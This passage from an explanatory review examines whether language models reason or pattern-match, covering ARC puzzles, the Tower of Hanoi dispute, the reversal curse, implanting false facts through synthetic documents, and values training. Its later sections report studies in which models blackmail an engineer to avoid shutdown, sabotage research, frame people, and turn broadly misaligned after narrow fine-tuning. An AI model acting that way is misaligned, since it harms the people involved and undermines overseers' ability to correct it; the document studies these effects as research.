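Beger and colleagues don't call such rules wrong, because they fit the examples. As with the coin at the end of the CoinRun level, several rules fit the same examples. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

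The models' rules also changed from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. o3 was right all three times or wrong all three times on 81.3% of them, but its rule stayed in the same class on only 54.3%. An unintended rule on one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model can't find the intended one.

Models' scores on these puzzles have risen quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 25% of them, compared with 91% for people. (The later figure of 73% for people counts only first attempts.) ARC-AGI-1 is a related but harder collection. The average person solves 64% of its public evaluation set, while GPT-5.2 solved about 79% at medium reasoning effort. On the still harder ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 solved about 23%. Newer models have come out since, so current scores are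 probably higher.

To test GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the grids with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left everything else the same. They ran each version twice.

| Collection | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They suspect that training on such puzzles has made GPT-5.2 depend partly on the digits. The model may instead read grids of digits better because they are much more common in ordinary text than grids of punctuation marks. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its success there doesn't depend on the digits.

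### When the test is at fault

A model can also fail because the prompt is faulty or because the required answer is too long to write out. Both explanations came up in a dispute over a 2025 paper from Apple.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the size of puzzles and kept the rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on top of a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

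2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15.

The researchers tested models that reason before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on small puzzles but failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't learned a general way to solve such problems.

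Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

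Lawsen also found that some versions of another puzzle were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. The models had scored zero for failing to solve these versions.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. The models were already failing at around 8 disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Their first error typically came at around move 40. They also struggled to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves.

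Later experiments support part of each side's case. In the Hanoi tests in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the token limit, so answer length wasn't the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks. But on solvable river crossings, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

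So the prompt caused the failures in the larger river crossings, but the length of the answer doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks. Random slips don't explain those failures well either. A model that slipped about once every 40 moves would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them.

Asking for a program, as Lawsen did, avoids the length problem but brings back memorisation. The usual program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. If a model writes the program correctly but can't carry out its steps, that gap is much like a potemkin.

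A failure on an altered riddle could also come from a reasonable guess that the question contains a mistake. People rarely ask how someone could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, so anyone who does has probably misremembered the riddle, and the helpful reply may be the answer to the original.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that expecting a trick is sensible because questions worded like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the models still don't check whether the question needs a trick. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain it. Researchers could learn more by stating in the prompt that the wording is exactly as intended, then asking on which day the cowboy left. If a model answers "Monday" and then explains that the horse's name is Sunday, the mistake can't be due to a misreading or a guess that the question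 contained a typing error.

### People also match patterns

Failing an altered problem does not prove a lack of understanding, since many people fail such problems too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 142 people with 46 language models on short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. If one word changes, so that the soup is on the table, the better answer is "colder", but both people and models often still choose "warmer".

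People got 71% of the questions right, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 70 people later retried some of the questions they had got wrong. They tended to make the same mistakes and gave reasons for them, so carelessness can't fully explain the mistakes.

Someone who chooses "warmer" surely knows that turning on a stove doesn't heat soup on a table. People usually answer correctly when the question is reversed and they are told that the soup got colder and asked where it was. A single failure on an altered problem is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks the concept, and the same should hold for models. Failures across many different versions are stronger evidence.

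The most accurate models answered less like people. Gemma 4 12B fitted the human answers best but was right only 61% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The fact that people also rely on pattern matching is therefore a weak excuse for the strongest models, which can evidently avoid many of these errors.

The researchers also looked inside the models and found neurons that respond to a scenario's specific content, such as whether it mentions a city or a painting, and neurons that respond to its causal structure. Altering the neurons' activity showed that the content-sensitive ones mattered more for how closely the models resembled people. This is causal evidence of pattern matching in the models. The evidence for people comes only from their answers, because nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain.

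### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a stricter test because there is no answer to memorise. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's criticism with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with an OpenAI model solving a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude was working far ahead of him. The proof is written in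 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Simple recall can't explain these results, since no table of existing answers could have contained the proofs. The models may have combined known techniques in new ways, but mathematicians do that too. A proof is also harder to get right for the wrong reasons than a visual puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4 could return the right colour using a rule about arbitrary numbers. In a proof, the reasoning is the answer, and the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow.

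Despite these successes, the same kind of system can fail on an altered riddle, perhaps partly because the conditions differed. The riddle experiment used earlier models, without thinking mode, and asked for an explanation of one sentence. It also had no equivalent of a proof checker, which catches mistakes that a model would otherwise leave in, to reject the answer about the horse.

Altered riddles are also designed to mislead the solver with a familiar answer, which open problems don't have. So a system could be excellent at finding new arguments and still fail to notice when an old one no longer applies.

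A mathematical version of the riddle test could help separate these explanations. A standard proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* have no common factor. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so *p* must be even. Writing *p* = 2*r* gives *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* must be even too, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that √4 is irrational, which is false because √4 is 2. The argument begins like the usual proof for √2, with *p*² = 4*q*², so *p* is even. But writing *p* = 2*r* gives *q*² = *r*², which doesn't make *q* even, so there is no contradiction. Current models would probably notice such an obvious change, so a real test would need a subtler one.

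If a model gave the familiar proof only when it had to answer quickly, the conditions of the riddle experiment would probably explain its errors there. If it gave the familiar proof even with plenty of time, and corrected itself only after a proof checker rejected the proof, more of its success on open problems would be due to the checker.

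## Models fine-tuned on new facts and values

It is hard to tell whether a model recalls an answer or works it out when nobody outside the company that trained it knows what was in its training text. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test, because researchers write the new training data themselves. They can invent a fact, train a model on documents about it, and ask about something that follows from the fact but appears in none of the documents. They can test values in a similar way, by training a model to behave well in one kind of situation and checking how it behaves in another.

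### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported an early negative result of this kind. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent facts about fictitious celebrities, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some facts the description always came before the name, and for others the name always came first. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

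| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model that could name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* couldn't answer "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" When the training facts gave the name first, a description made the right name no more likely than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help.

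A model such as GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A if the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the problem wasn't a lack of logic. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which one block of parameters links names to descriptions and another links descriptions to names. It proves that training on sentences in only one order leaves the block for the reverse order at zero.

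*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence should be reversible. Whales are mammals, but not all mammals are whales. This objection doesn't apply to the invented celebrities, because each description fitted only one person.

Some training methods produce correct answers in both directions by hiding words in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, so it sometimes has to supply the name from the description. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this training raised accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities from almost 0% to 86.4% for one model and 45.0% for another. When the training never hid the names, accuracy stayed at 0%.

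In both models, however, the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the second model, a linear probe couldn't distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. The models seem to store the two directions separately, like entries in a French–English dictionary and an English–French one. A linear probe could miss a more complicated link between them, but correct answers in both directions don't prove that a model has stored a single fact.

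### Inferring a fact that no example states

A year after the reversal curse paper, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported a surprising success in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between familiar cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, but none identified it as Paris.

A single distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A circle around a second city crosses the first at at most two points, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. The model therefore had to combine examples to locate the city. Treutlein and colleagues used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single distance would reveal the location, and they added some noise. Each model learned five hidden cities at once, from 5,045 examples each.

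When asked which city the code name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time. They assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The training examples never mentioned food, and the models could not write out any reasoning.

In another task, the models learned unnamed functions from individual input-output pairs, such as 19 giving 6. They could often write the function's definition (here, divide by 3 and round down). They could also work backwards from an output to an input, although training had only gone forwards.

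In the reversal experiments, models could use a fact from the prompt but not one from training. In the cities experiment, GPT-3.5 learned from training but essentially failed when its prompt contained up to 200 of the same examples. The likely reason is that the model already knew a lot about Paris, including its country, food and distance from other cities. Fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to this knowledge, whereas Uriah Hawthorne was entirely new to the model. Treutlein and colleagues similarly attribute the success with functions to the model already knowing how to invert simple ones.

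The choice of hidden cities may also have improved the results, since all five were world-famous and a tendency to guess famous places would have helped. The predicted distances were off by an average of 283 km, which is more than the distance between Paris and Brussels. Performance was also unreliable on harder tasks. When the models had to apply two functions in sequence, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

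### Implanting false facts

Fine-tuning can also contradict what a model already knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They measured "belief depth", meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. The facts fell into four classes:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
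- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers compared three methods of implanting a fact. The simplest was a prompt, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive versions per fact and the researchers used the best. Another method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the parameters that link a subject to an object, for example so that the model links the ideal temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F. In the third method, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

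The researchers tested each fact in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in tasks only distantly related to it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Second, they tested whether the fact withstood challenges by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, or having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false statement resembled those for true ones.

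| Method | Distant questions | Challenges | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Parameter editing | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Synthetic documents | Passed | Mostly passed | Passed | Passed only for some plausible events |

Egregious facts were often exceptions, even with synthetic documents. The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to check a text that stated it. This resembles the conflicting answers about haikus and game theory that Mancoridis and colleagues found.

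A model given the false fact in its prompt applied it to distantly related questions and passed the ordinary probe, but often abandoned it when challenged, so one measure isn't enough.

For the stricter probe, the researchers used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Among the false facts implanted with documents, the probe missed all the events set after the training data ends and three of the five earlier events. It caught most of the others.

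The later events are weak evidence of a deep change, because the model had no knowledge that contradicted them and often accepted them before any fine-tuning. But the facts that the probe classified as false may be more deeply learned than this result suggests. The synthetic documents used many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of these words instead of falsehood.

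Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for distant ones. However, the researchers had built the varied documents around descriptions that included the fact's background and likely effects, so some documents may have contained answers to the distant questions. The city task is a stricter test of inference in this respect, because its examples contained nothing about food or countries.

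Training a model on ordinary documents does something different from teaching it to pretend that a fact is true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that a fact was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the fact as true.

But the models didn't seem to weigh the evidence for what they learned. The researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This made the models less likely to accept the egregious facts but had little effect on the others. Yet when asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. Qwen3-32B also rarely changed its position while reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions.

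### Which lessons about values carry over

There is no standard set of correct answers for values, so researchers often test them in situations where almost everyone agrees what a model shouldn't do. In 2025, Anthropic found that in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used tests of this kind to compare training methods, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them.

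In one set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 had opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it took them.

| Further training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
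| More of these, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering many other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on those audits, despite using far less data. Anthropic's publicly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same weakness. It was trained on the similar dilemmas and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

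In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so the data's difference from the test was not the only reason they worked. But rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The comparison between 15% and 3% is better evidence that reasons matter, because the AI behaved well in both of those datasets.

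Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, using a method like that of Slocum and colleagues, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, so they had probably done more than memorise the text. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 had also misbehaved more often in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Part of what the models learned therefore seems to be tied to a character called Claude.

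Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the advice data were the best of many datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

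### When a narrow lesson spreads

Narrow training sometimes changes a model much more than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment found misaligned answers in 20% of replies to eight selected questions, but only 6% of replies to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

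Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

One explanation is that the model learned the intended concept but applied it too widely. If so, a model trained on insecure code should put security flaws into programs where they don't belong, but this doesn't easily explain why it would praise dictators. The other explanation is that the model learned a different concept, such as answering as a malicious person would. The training examples fit both concepts, just as the CoinRun levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right".

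A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the second explanation. They presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so that writing it no longer suggested bad intentions, and the broad effect largely disappeared.

The OpenAI researchers also examined GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many separate features. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", was more active after the harmful training. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and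 domination. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened a concept that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

Nadaf tested whether such a concept exists before the harmful training begins. A 14-billion-parameter model read identical text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing the part of the activations that carried it throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding that part to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

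This is strong causal evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked everything the training taught, not just generalization beyond that behaviour. The security-course control also didn't work in this model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the same code presented as course material.

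A single "villain" concept is probably also too simple an explanation. The OpenAI researchers noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control, while those trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, after training on 13 datasets. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict where misalignment would appear.

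*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to describing models in human terms at all, and argues for explanations based on how the training data relate to what the model already represents. Superficial features of the data do matter. The OpenAI researchers found that 200 harmless examples could fully reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast recovery at first, but attributes most of it to the length of the training replies. When the reply lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again.

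On balance, these models seem to have learned a different concept rather than applied the intended one too widely. But they probably learned a mixture of related tendencies that varied with the data.

### Broad behaviour without a grasp of reasons

Good behaviour that carries over to new situations doesn't show that a model has grasped the reasons for it. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to suggest robbing banks, even though the car advice contains no argument for doing so.

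Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe one way this can happen. In many experiments where models drew unexpectedly wide conclusions from their training data, fine-tuning had essentially added a constant vector to the activations:

new activations = old activations + *v*

The vector *v* is the same for every input and pushes the model towards a general concept. It contains no rule for when the concept applies, so any sensitivity to the details of a case must come from the rest of the network. When the researchers trained only such a vector, the model drew the same broad conclusions.

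Training on ethical advice may work in a similar way, by pushing the model towards a conscientious character. That would explain why stories about unrelated situations reduced blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. After the advice training, the model wrote that blackmail would be "manipulative and unethical" and that the company had the right to replace it. But such explanations may not determine its actions, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added didn't match how it actually did so.

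One reply is that fine-tuning a model towards a character can produce good behaviour in new cases only if the model already represents what that character would do in them. Any understanding of the reasons would then come from the original training, and fine-tuning would only bring it into use. The City 50337 case is similar, because the distances didn't teach the model anything about French food.

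The improvement from 15% to 3% could have come from the reasons themselves or from the character the replies showed, since a reply that gives ethical reasons is also a clearer example of a conscientious character. Kutasov and colleagues varied how much ethical reasoning the replies contained. A sharper test would keep the actions the same and vary which reasons the replies gave.

Suppose researchers train two models on the same examples of an AI declining to read an employee's private emails, except that the AI explains in one dataset that the employee hasn't consented and in the other that company rules forbid it. They could then test both models on cases where the employee consents but the rules forbid reading the emails, and on cases where the rules allow it but the employee objects. If training only gave the models a general push towards good character, they should behave alike. If the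 first model follows consent and the second follows the rules, including in situations unrelated to email, the reasons in the training data are shaping what they do.
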